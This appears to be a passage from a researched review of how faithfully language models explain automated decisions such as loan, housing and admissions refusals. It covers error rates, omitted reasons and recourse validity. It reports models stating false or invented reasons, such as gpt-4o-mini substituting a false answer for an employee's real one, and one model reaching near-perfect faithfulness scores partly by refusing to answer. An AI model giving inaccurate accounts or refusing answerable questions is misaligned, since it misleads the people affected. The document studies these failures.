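Removing protected attributes from the prompt can make letters less accurate. When writing to employees with outside job offers, gpt-4o-mini sometimes replaced the employee's real answer with the most common answer among employees who would have been promoted. It did so in 6 of 38 letters when the prompt disclosed sex, age and health problems, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt omitted them. It then based its explanation on the false answer, telling employees that their supposed lack of offers "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". Among women, value accuracy fell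 from 95.6% with the attributes disclosed to 84.2% without them.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or prompt conditions, none involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or gpt-4.1. These two models made too few errors to show a clear pattern, although with 100 people per dataset the study could have missed small differences.

When the prompt disclosed race, 38% of Claude's letters to non-white law school applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. The statement matches the record, but it takes up space in a letter of at most 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it didn't. There were only three such inputs, so the difference was less than half an input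 per letter.

### How far to trust the counts

The extractor is also a language model and can misread a letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a model from xAI, which had made none of the five letter-writing models. They checked its output for 100 letters by hand and found no errors in 94 of them. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three inputs and one missed probability. They also checked every significant group difference for extraction errors and found none.

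The extractor is accurate enough to show that gpt-4o-mini gets more than a quarter of signs wrong, but it is less adequate for the best models. It misread three values in 100 letters. If each letter states at least three values, that is an error rate of up to 1%, about the same as the 1.1% of values that Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to get wrong. Some of the errors attributed to Claude may therefore be extraction errors.

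The extractor could also miss errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues consider this unlikely because the extractor in the 2024 study, gpt-4o, flagged all 60 texts that the researchers had generated from scrambled SHAP tables. But a scrambled table usually produces several errors in one text, and detecting any one of them was enough to flag it, so the test does not establish how often the extractor would catch a single wrong sign in an otherwise correct letter.

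Differences between studies are much larger than these uncertainties. On the German loan data, the July 2024 version of Mistral Large had a sign accuracy of 98.8% in the first study, while the December 2025 version had 81.0% in the second. The newer model had a harder task. The first study included both good and bad outcomes and asked the model to describe what had moved the prediction, whereas the second asked it to tell a person why the decision had gone against them. The studies also used different trained models and prompts, so the cause of the drop is uncertain, and a lender can't assume that a published accuracy will hold for its own letters.

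The second study used older models, such as gpt-4o-mini from July 2024 and gpt-4.1 from April 2025. The researchers used a more recent one, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their manuscript. They expect faithfulness to keep improving, because the two most expensive of their five models were also the most faithful. At the listed prices, even a Claude letter costs less than a cent, which weakens their worry that poorer institutions will send worse letters. Privacy is a better reason than price to use a small model, because an organisation can run it on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company.

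### Copying a list and writing prose

Language models can reproduce a ranking almost perfectly when they don't have to explain it. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranked inputs behind 500 loan predictions from each of two credit models. They asked only for a ranked list of names. The 3,000 lists contained one error, in which a count of late payments over two years was written as "in Past 2 Months". GPT-4-turbo is older than any of the models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, so the rank errors in those models' letters probably come from writing the explanation, not from difficulty reading the record. But the lists contained no signs or values, so the experiment didn't test whether models report those correctly.

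In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking and asked the models to name the four most important of 24 inputs. Without worked examples, the models picked 6–23% of the correct inputs on average, compared with about 17% for random picks. A language model's assumptions about what matters in loan decisions are thus a poor guide to what mattered in a particular credit model.

### Measuring omissions by weight

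The share of inputs missing from the Antwerp letters was small, but it may be larger for weaker models. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one explanation by phi-2, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to spend the loan on a business venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the most important factor. Pratama and Tseng stress that a single case gives no error rate. Because they set phi-2 to choose the most probable next word every time, it would make the same mistakes on every run.

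Leaving out the main factor is worse than leaving out a minor one, but both lower a simple count by the same amount. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, instead weight each input by the size of its SHAP value. For the fictitious applicant, the three sizes are 0.26, 0.11 and 0.07, which total 0.44. A letter that left out only her time in the job would cover 0.33 of the 0.44, or 75%, while one that left out only her debt-to-income ratio would cover 0.18, or 41%.

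NEURON explains to clinicians why a trained model predicts that a heart-failure patient in intensive care is likely to die in hospital. The researchers generated an explanation 30 times from the same patient data and SHAP values. On average, the explanations mentioned inputs carrying 94.2% of the SHAP weight, but they often left out or misstated details about them. A stricter measure, which requires an input's name, value and direction all to be right, gave 71.8%.

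Both figures come from 30 texts that mentioned essentially the same inputs, so they are closer to one test than to 30. The researchers also scored each text against recalculated SHAP values that differed slightly from those in the prompt, and this may account for some of the shortfall.

Neither measure counts claims that the language model added. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the model introduced outside information despite strict instructions, but they give no rate, and no clinicians assessed the texts. A smaller model they tried, gemma3:4b, sometimes stated that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data in the prompt showed otherwise. The weighted measure still counts such a false statement as a mention of the drug, so it can raise a text's coverage but never lower it.

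## Why does a model with the right facts still get them wrong?

A language model writes a letter one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the letter so far, and the software picks one. The decision record in the prompt strongly affects these probabilities, but so does what the model learned in training. Nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against the record.

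Suppose the model is writing to the fictitious loan applicant and has just produced the words "Your credit history". According to the record, the applicant missed no payments, and credit history was not a reason for the refusal. But refusal letters that mention credit history usually do so because it hurt the applicant, so "also counted against you" is a likely continuation.

### When a learned association beats the record

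Researchers test this by giving a model a fact that contradicts what it learned in training and checking which version its answer uses. If the model only has to repeat the fact, it nearly always gives the version in the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the answer from the supplied passage in 94–100% of cases.

The test closest to letter writing comes from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They took 912 sets of true facts about Czech and Slovak matters and made a false version of each by swapping names, places and dates for others of the same kind. Nine open-weight models turned the sets into sentences, and another language model scored from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the supplied facts. Texts from true facts averaged 4.49 and texts from false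 ones 4.44. This small gap may come from the scoring. On a sample that people also scored, the scoring model gave higher scores than they did. It overscored texts from true facts more than texts from false ones, and that difference was several times larger than the gap.

There were clear cases, though, of a model overriding the data it was given. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, received a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 but wrote the real year, 1620, even though its instructions were to use only the supplied facts and keep every value exactly.

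On this evidence, a good model should have little trouble copying "46%" or "8 months" from the loan record. Models have more trouble with the direction of a factor's effect. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in their SHAP tables, the models often reported the direction that seemed sensible instead of the one in the table. A likely explanation is that copying a value takes no knowledge of the world, whereas explaining how a credit history affected a loan decision does. *Task Matters* (2025) supports this. It found that a conflict between the prompt and learned knowledge lowered performance whenever the task required knowledge, and that models kept relying on what they had learned even when they were supposed to use only the passage.

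In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested associations that lead models to a wrong conclusion. They wrote 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one of them tempting but unworkable. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model has to decide whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The prompts contained the information needed, yet error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. These rates don't carry over to ordinary prompts because the researchers designed the questions to mislead.

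Hu and colleagues explain the errors in terms of odds. A wrong answer starts with better odds if its association is more common in the training data, and the prompt then shifts those odds. If the usual association is 20 times as common as the correct one, and the prompt favours the correct one by a factor of 5, the wrong answer still leads by 4 to 1. Their main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two candidates at all, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also could not measure how common the associations were in the training data. One indirect test, using questions about scientists, went against the simplest version of the idea because models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

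The experiments therefore show that a learned association can override the prompt, but not that it does so because it was frequent in training. Studying the network's internal workings has not settled the question either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Some heads favour the prompt and others favour learned knowledge, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

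### Training texts that contain more than their source

Before general-purpose language models, researchers trained specialised models to turn records into prose, a task known as data-to-text generation. Each training example paired a record with a human-written text, the reference. The reference often contained facts that the record lacked, which is called source-reference divergence. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from a restaurant dataset, where the reference includes "is reasonably priced" but the record contains no such fact.

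*Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives two main origins for such mismatches. First, records and references often came from different sources and only partly covered the same facts. Second, people write in more general terms than those in a table. One reference includes the phrase "fun game", a judgement that no cell in the table supports.

When the reference texts in training data include details missing from the input, a model can match them only by guessing, so it learns to guess. It can also learn to omit facts when the references leave them out. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) attributes both hallucinations and omissions to these mismatches between input and reference. The mismatches explain contradictions less well. In an example from *Survey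 of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the text gives a sports team's results as 18–4 although the data lists five losses.

Early researchers tried two kinds of remedy. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, suspected that models were writing content phrases without attending to the source. They added a confidence score to make the model attend to the source where necessary, and human evaluators found the resulting biographies more faithful. Other researchers changed the data, which tests divergence more directly. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) cites Nie and colleagues, who reduced hallucinations by automatically cleaning the training records. The paper then cleans data with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

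The cause is well supported for those specialised models. It may also explain errors in today's letters, but that is a conjecture, because current language models learn mostly from text with no record attached. A real refusal letter may mention recent applications to other lenders because the loan officer saw them in the file. A model that has learned from many such letters might add the same detail to the fictitious applicant's letter, even though that applicant's record shows no such applications. To test this, researchers would have to retrain a large model without those letters, which would be very expensive.

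### Requests for content that the record lacks

The loan record gives a 12-month minimum for time in the current job, but not the lender's reason for it. A model prompted to explain why each factor matters must therefore supply a reason that isn't in the record. It might write that people in new jobs lose them more often, which may or may not be why the lender set the rule.

For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), a researcher at the AI company Kamiwaza, generated documents from a database so that he knew exactly what they contained. He then asked 35 open-weight models about things the documents never mentioned. At its best setting, the best model invented an answer 1.2% of the time and the worst 78%, while the median was about 25%.

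Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts, but this did little to stop it from inventing them. It answered 90% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document, yet invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. The model and documents were the same in both cases, which is good evidence that the unanswerable questions caused the inventions. An instruction to give a cause for every fact similarly demands an answer whether or not there is one.

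*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) found the same kind of error in lists. When asked for requirements, some models added plausible items that were not in the reference material. A model listing the reasons for a refusal could add false ones in the same way.

Models do worse on causal questions than on questions about stated facts, even when the causal questions have answers. In *HalluWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers to 3.7% of questions about facts in the supplied text and 20.1% of causal questions. Some of the difference arises because the causal questions were harder, since they required the model to work out what would happen next.

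### Rewards for complete-sounding answers

Developers usually tune language models on human preferences, and raters reward coherent answers, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. A rater who reads a loan letter without the record behind it can't tell that a reason is invented or missing. She may prefer three fluent reasons to the two real ones, and a confident sentence to an admission that the record gives no explanation.

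The evidence that this causes errors is indirect. In Roig's tests, a model's family predicted how often it invented answers better than its size did. Three Llama 3.1 models, which differed in parameter count by a factor of up to about 50, invented answers at rates of 27–50%, while some smaller models from other developers stayed below 8%. This suggests that training matters but doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

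*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, often increases hallucination. But the survey covers training for reasoning, not for human preference, and says the effect on fully trained models is disputed. A proper test would compare letters written by the same model from the same records before and after preference tuning. Without that comparison, it remains a conjecture that preference tuning contributes to faulty decision letters.

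### Too little room

The faithful letter to the fictitious applicant has 65 words. With a limit of 50, the model could drop the 15-word sentence on her credit history and still give both reasons and the right to a review. If the prompt also included an instruction to add a 20-word apology, the model would have to leave out something required. The sentence about the review comes last and is the shortest in the letter apart from the refusal.

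A tight limit makes that competition unavoidable, but experiments have only partly tested how models respond to it. Kochelka and colleagues gave their models between one and nine facts at a time, and faithfulness generally fell as the number grew. More facts also create more chances for every other kind of error, so this result doesn't show how much of the fall came from omissions.

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) shows the trade-off between conciseness and completeness more clearly. It compares several ways of having GPT-4.1 summarise a document and also tests newer models. In one method, the model first picked out the most important sentences, then wrote the summary from a prompt containing both the document and those sentences. Human raters gave these summaries 4.42 out of 5 for conciseness but only 2.77 for completeness, while GPT-5's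 summaries scored 3.17 for conciseness and 4.48 for completeness. When summarising a text on cutting vegetables, the extraction method left out the final cut.

These summaries differ in method and model as well as length, so they don't show how many reasons a model would leave out under a given word limit. The effect of disclaimers is also uncertain. Claude's law school letters with a statement that race had played no role mentioned fewer secondary inputs, but they still covered nearly all the main ones.

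### Negation, limits and signs

A model can misread the entry "Not a reason: credit history" as saying that credit history was a reason, because only the word "not" rules it out. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The model may still answer "Einstein" because he is so strongly associated with relativity.

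In their experiment, each of 2,925 questions described a scientist and added a fact that ruled out one of two candidates. When the prompt contained only the candidates' names, models chose wrongly in 2.5–37% of cases. When it contained both profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of eight model settings made no errors. A model with a short record in its prompt should therefore rarely overlook such an exclusion, at least when it only has to choose between two answers.

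A model can also misread whether a high or low number favors the applicant. The 40% debt limit is a maximum, so lower is better, but the 12 months in the job are a minimum. With SHAP values, a model might mistake the minus sign next to the credit history for a mark against the applicant.

In most of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues counted, a model described a helpful input as harmful. If confusion about "lower is better" quantities were the main cause, errors would occur in both directions, and a model would also present the debt ratio as a strength. A tendency to list weaknesses in refusal letters fits the pattern better. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a model the same case twice, once with the probability of default and once with the probability of repayment. Until then, the effect of "lower is better" quantities is plausible but unproven.

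### What "use only these facts" changes

Telling a model not to use outside facts is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has had mixed results in tests. Kochelka and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt that told the models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative and not to correct or hedge it. The average score changed by 0.012 points, and nearly half the texts were identical to the earlier ones. However, the earlier texts had few errors to correct, so the instruction could still help where errors are common.

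Instructions of this kind can also make answers less accurate. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested a prompt that told six models how to use the supplied context and when to abstain. When the context was a single helpful passage, correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. Abstentions rose by less than one percentage point, so most of the loss came from wrong answers. The prompt changed several instructions at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

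*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that "don't make it up" prompts brought most models close to a perfect faithfulness score. ChatGPT-5-mini achieved this partly by refusing to answer, and it failed to retrieve facts that were in the text. In a loan letter, the same caution could lead a model to omit the second reason, and a measure that counts only false statements would show an improvement.

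Explaining how to read the record appears to be more useful than telling the model to "use only these facts", because it addresses a specific misreading instead of leaving the model to interpret the facts. Detailed instructions clearly improved sign accuracy in experiments by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. For the loan case, such an instruction might explain that a minus sign means the factor helped the applicant.

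### What temperature 0 changes

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for token i, pᵢ is the probability of choosing it, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the model has written "Your credit history counted" and the correct next word is "in", as in "in your favour". The model gives "in" a score of 1 and "against", as in "against you", a score of 2. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of choosing "against" is 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

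Temperature 0 therefore makes this error certain. If the scores were reversed, it would remove a 27% risk of error. It makes the output more repeatable, which helps with testing, but it can't correct scores that rank the wrong answer first.

Temperature has had a modest effect in tests. Roig tested four temperatures from 0 to 1 on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but the lowest rate of invented answers in only 47%. His conclusion that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models is a little strong, because the other 53% is split among three settings and 0 may still have been the best single choice. For a given model, changing the temperature rarely moved overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

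In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a paper on rewriting personal documents, GPT-4.1-nano averaged 2.48 detected errors at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The difference may be chance, since results varied so much between runs, but there is no sign that temperature 0 prevents additions.

### What reasoning before answering changes

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Whether this helps depends on the question, as these error rates from *HalluWorld* and from Hu and colleagues show:

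| Task | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stated facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Questions about stated facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Choice between two supplied profiles | DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4% | 0% |
| Causal questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Causal questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% |

The tasks in the first three rows resemble checking that 46% is above 40%, or that the letter gives both reasons. Causal questions are more like explaining why the lender cares about time in the job. *HalluWorld* hypothesizes that the increase occurs because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate steps.

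Results for longer texts are less consistent. Yuan and Zhang found GPT-5 the most faithful of the models and methods they compared, but its scores fell as they increased its reasoning effort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning sometimes raised the scores and sometimes lowered them. When that model described tables, one of the two measures stayed at about 99% at every setting, while the other dropped slightly with reasoning. Both measures are automatic, and they used only 100 documents from each dataset.

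In the study of advice to international students, reasoning models tended to add details missing from the reference material, which lowered their faithfulness scores. But on a second measure, which checks a text segment by segment, GPT models with reasoning were among those with the fewest unsupported claims.

An organisation that runs a small model on its own computers has more cause for concern. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models were especially prone to making statements that contradict the supplied text or have no support in it. A validator that checks only the letter won't catch such statements in the reasoning, but they can still influence what the model writes next.

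### Error rates with a supplied source

Vectara, a company that tracks hallucination, measured how often models depart from a source in summaries, answers and descriptions of data. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the method, in which a language model judges each text using human-annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The models on the list date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

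Documents are also much longer than decision records. The loan record has fewer than 100 words, while Roig's median of 25% comes from prompts of about 32,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, even the best model invented answers to more than 10% of the questions about things missing from the documents.

The short sets of facts that Kochelka and colleagues used are a closer match. They counted errors separately for models of different sizes:

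| Error | Share of texts, large models | Share of texts, small models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Missing fact | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Reversed relation | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Wrong or added name, date or other entity | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

The ranges cover facts that the models had classified as true, false or fictional. The large models have more than 100 billion parameters, and the small ones up to a few billion. The small models' figures include many failed attempts to write Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, so these models would probably do better in English.

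The large models' rates are low, but they apply to texts that only had to restate facts, not explain a decision or give advice. The rates also depend on the judge, which gave the same score as human annotators for about two-thirds of the texts and scored more leniently than they did on average.

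## When does leaving out a true reason mislead the person?

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the federal limit of $100,000, and it owns a home that it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, received the rules and the application and explained only that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right paragraph of the regulation. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will still refuse it because of the home.

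*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this case to show how an explanation can mislead someone when every statement in it is true. The family is fictitious, but the model did write the explanation. The missing reason may have been the easier one to deal with. According to the government's online text of the regulation (eCFR, *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*), the ban on homeowners doesn't apply to a family that is offering the home for sale. A family that knew about both reasons could have put the house on the market before applying again.

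### Recourse validity

Recourse means a way for the person to get a different decision. Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could reverse the decision. The request must also stay the same, so advising a student to apply for a different type of aid doesn't count.

In symbols, let x be the person's case and D the decision function, so that D(x) = DENY. Take the facts that the explanation gives as reasons, remove any that define the request itself, and call the rest Δ. Then:

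RV = 1 if there is a case y with D(y) = ALLOW that matches x on every fact outside Δ; otherwise RV = 0

The measure is undefined if the explanation cites no facts, or if the request itself guarantees a refusal.

Suppose the letter to the fictitious loan applicant cites only her debt-to-income ratio, so Δ contains one fact. Even if she paid off all her debt, she would have been in her job for only 8 months, and the lender requires 12, so RV = 0. If the letter cites both her ratio and her time in the job, a ratio of 38% and 14 months in the job would get her the loan, so RV = 1.

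The measure detects little besides harmful omissions. A letter that cites both reasons but wrongly adds her credit history as a third also has RV = 1, because changing the other two facts still works. Citing more facts can never lower the score, so a letter that cited every fact in her file would pass. Arunkumar V therefore also reports precision, the share of the cited facts that belong to a real reason.

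### Why one true reason may not be enough

To work out which facts an explanation has to cite, we can define a reason as a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are, and that includes no unnecessary facts. The loan applicant's refusal has two reasons, the debt ratio and the time in job, each of which is enough on its own.

An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it cites nothing from one of the reasons, no change to the cited facts can lead to approval, because the facts in that reason stay the same and are enough for a refusal. If it cites at least one fact from every reason, the facts that stay the same don't contain a complete reason. They can't guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval. Mathematicians call such a set of cited facts a hitting set.

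The argument is much older than language models. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states it for classifiers and traces it to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. Arunkumar V adds only the condition that the request stays the same. The 2022 paper also shows that a fact belongs to some reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal change that would reverse the decision, so an applicant who acts on an invented reason always does something unnecessary.

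A single reason is enough when all the reasons have a fact in common. The loan applicant's two reasons have none, so a letter that gives only one of them isn't enough. Suppose instead that the lender waived both limits for anyone with a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower can't. Her reasons would then be {debt ratio, no guarantor} and {time in job, no guarantor}. A letter that gave only the first would leave out a true reason, but she could still get the loan by finding a guarantor.

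Leaving out a true reason misleads the applicant if that reason would still be enough for a refusal after they had dealt with the others. The lender can check this against its rules before a language model writes the explanation.

### Seven sets of rules

Arunkumar V checked how common the problem is in seven sets of rules adapted from real ones. Three set eligibility for US food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid. Two are example policies in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in a computer system. The last two come from Gatekeeper, which checks software before it runs on a cluster of servers.

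Each set became a small program in which every fact has only a few possible values, such as assets above or below the limit, so the program could be run on every combination of facts to find all the reasons exactly. In six of the seven sets, 95–100% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. The exception was a Cedar policy modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, where every reason involves the person's role, so any one reason is enough for recourse.

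These percentages count each combination of facts once. In the public-housing program, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that lead to refusal have two or more reasons. The share of rejected families with two or more reasons could be far smaller, because some combinations are more common among real families than others.

The programs also simplify the law. For example, the SNAP rules cover only one-person households, and the housing rules fix the asset limit at $100,000, although the housing department adjusts it every year. These simplifications matter little for testing whether models report all the reasons under a given set of rules, but they would matter a lot if someone used the programs to advise applicants, which Arunkumar V expressly warns against.

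### Correct explanations that don't help

For the main experiment, Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one reason from each set of rules, 420 cases in all. Twenty language models explained them, five times per prompt. The standard prompt contained the rules, the facts, the outcome and an instruction to write two to four sentences for a log. Across this and several other prompts, the models wrote 141,750 explanations.

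A language model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program then calculated recourse validity. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict as the extractor on 95% of them. In eight of the nine disagreements, the explanation was valid under the extractor's labels but not under the hand labels, so the published validity rates may be slightly too high. Because only one person labelled the explanations, there is no measure of how often two careful readers would disagree about what a text presents as a reason.

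The experiment compared recourse validity with three measures of correctness. The simplest, fidelity, records whether an explanation names a reason that the rule program also reports. Arunkumar V used AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to show how well each measure separates useful explanations from useless ones. Fidelity reached 0.93 for the small open models when the refusal had one reason. On refusals with several reasons, all three measures scored 0.48–0.49 across the 20 models. Fidelity still reached only 0.56 when explanations of the same case were compared, so the result is not just a side effect of mixing easy and hard cases.

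The models' explanations included a true reason in 74–97% of refusals that had several reasons. But in 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, the person would still have been rejected after changing everything the explanation cited. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%.

Explanations with two or more complete reasons were recourse-valid 75% of the time, compared with 49% for those with one and 48% for those with none. Part of this follows from the definition, since an explanation that covers every reason must be valid. The more informative finding is that explanations giving one true reason in full were hardly more likely to help than those giving none.

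An explanation can also help without stating any reason in full, because one fact from each reason is enough. Twenty-three percent of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete. In the guarantor example, a letter that cited the debt ratio and the time in the job but didn't mention guarantors would be recourse-valid but incomplete.

### Which models gave recourse

On refusals with several reasons, the explanations of the five frontier models, which are among the most capable commercial ones, were recourse-valid 92–99% of the time. The four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44% to 97%, and the 11 with 8 to 21 billion from 23% to 70%. Results in every group fell as the number of reasons rose:

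| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts that must change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The bottom row is based on only 34 cases. Part of the drop may also come from the length limit, since an explanation of two to four sentences has little room for four or five facts.

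Reasoning before answering raised four open models' scores from 40–77% to 89–99%, although they cited fewer than one extra fact on average. In the hardest cases, those with four or more reasons, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored 76% at their usual settings. High reasoning effort raised Sonnet to 93% and Luna to 88%, but Haiku only to 78%.

The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both scored 99%, but on average 17–19% of the facts they gave as reasons were not part of any actual reason. The number of facts they cited does not by itself explain these scores, because citing the same number at random would have scored only 39–45%. Still, someone who acted on everything in these explanations would do unnecessary work, and a validator that compared the explanations with a record of the reasons would flag the extra facts as invented.

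These models had a harder task than one that writes from a decision record, because the prompt contained the rules but no list of the reasons, and the models had to work out which rules applied. The results are most relevant to an organisation that pastes its policy and a case file into a prompt. Results are much worse when the prompt also leaves out the policy. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing when it saw only the case and the outcome.

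### Which true reason the model picks

In a side experiment, Arunkumar V used eight invented rules for blocking the actions of AI agents. The software checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. When Claude Haiku 4.5 named exactly one valid rule, it named the first in the list 96% of the time, compared with 39% by chance. The open models followed the order less closely and tended to name striking violations, such as sending data to an unknown internet domain.

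The order of the rules never affects whether the software blocks an action, but reversing it made the explanations more useful. The share that were recourse-valid rose from 32% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 87% for Haiku.

Haiku's choice is defensible because the first rule that applied is the one that stopped the action. But the same logic can leave a decision record incomplete. If a lender's software stops at the first failed check and logs only that one, a rejection letter can match the record, yet the applicant may fix the stated problem and then fail the next check. To avoid this, the software would have to run the remaining checks after the first failure.

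### Asking a judge the right question

An organisation may not be able to calculate recourse validity exactly, so Arunkumar V tested whether another language model could judge it. Three models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They received the rules, the case and the explanation, and answered three questions: whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the cited facts would reverse the decision, and how good the explanation was overall. The table shows how well each rating separated valid explanations from invalid ones:

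| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC: are the reasons correct? | AUROC: would acting on them work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked whether the explanations were correct, all three judges approved most of them. This is understandable, since an explanation can be correct and still omit a reason. Arunkumar V cites a similar result by Zhao and colleagues, whose judges spotted incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions at a rate close to chance.

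The second question is the definition of recourse validity in plain words, so a strong judge given the rules should answer it well. Qwen3.8-27B did not, so an organisation would need exact answers for at least a sample of cases to find out whether its own judge is good enough.

The good results for overall quality depend partly on the order of the questions. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations. Answering the question about acting on the explanation first had probably made its quality ratings depend more on the outcome. An organisation that wants to know whether explanations help people should ask the judge that question directly.

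### Asking for every reason or supplying them

Arunkumar V also compared ways of getting better explanations in the first place. For three of the small models, the study tried the full range of prompts on refusals with several reasons:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two to four sentences | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
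| Explain to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Name every rule, two to four sentences | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Name every rule, at any length | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Smallest sufficient change supplied | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason supplied | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the model what would need to change, probably the first thing a developer would try, made no real difference. Asking it to address the person helped, but mainly because that prompt allowed a longer text. The gain disappeared under the original limit of two to four sentences.

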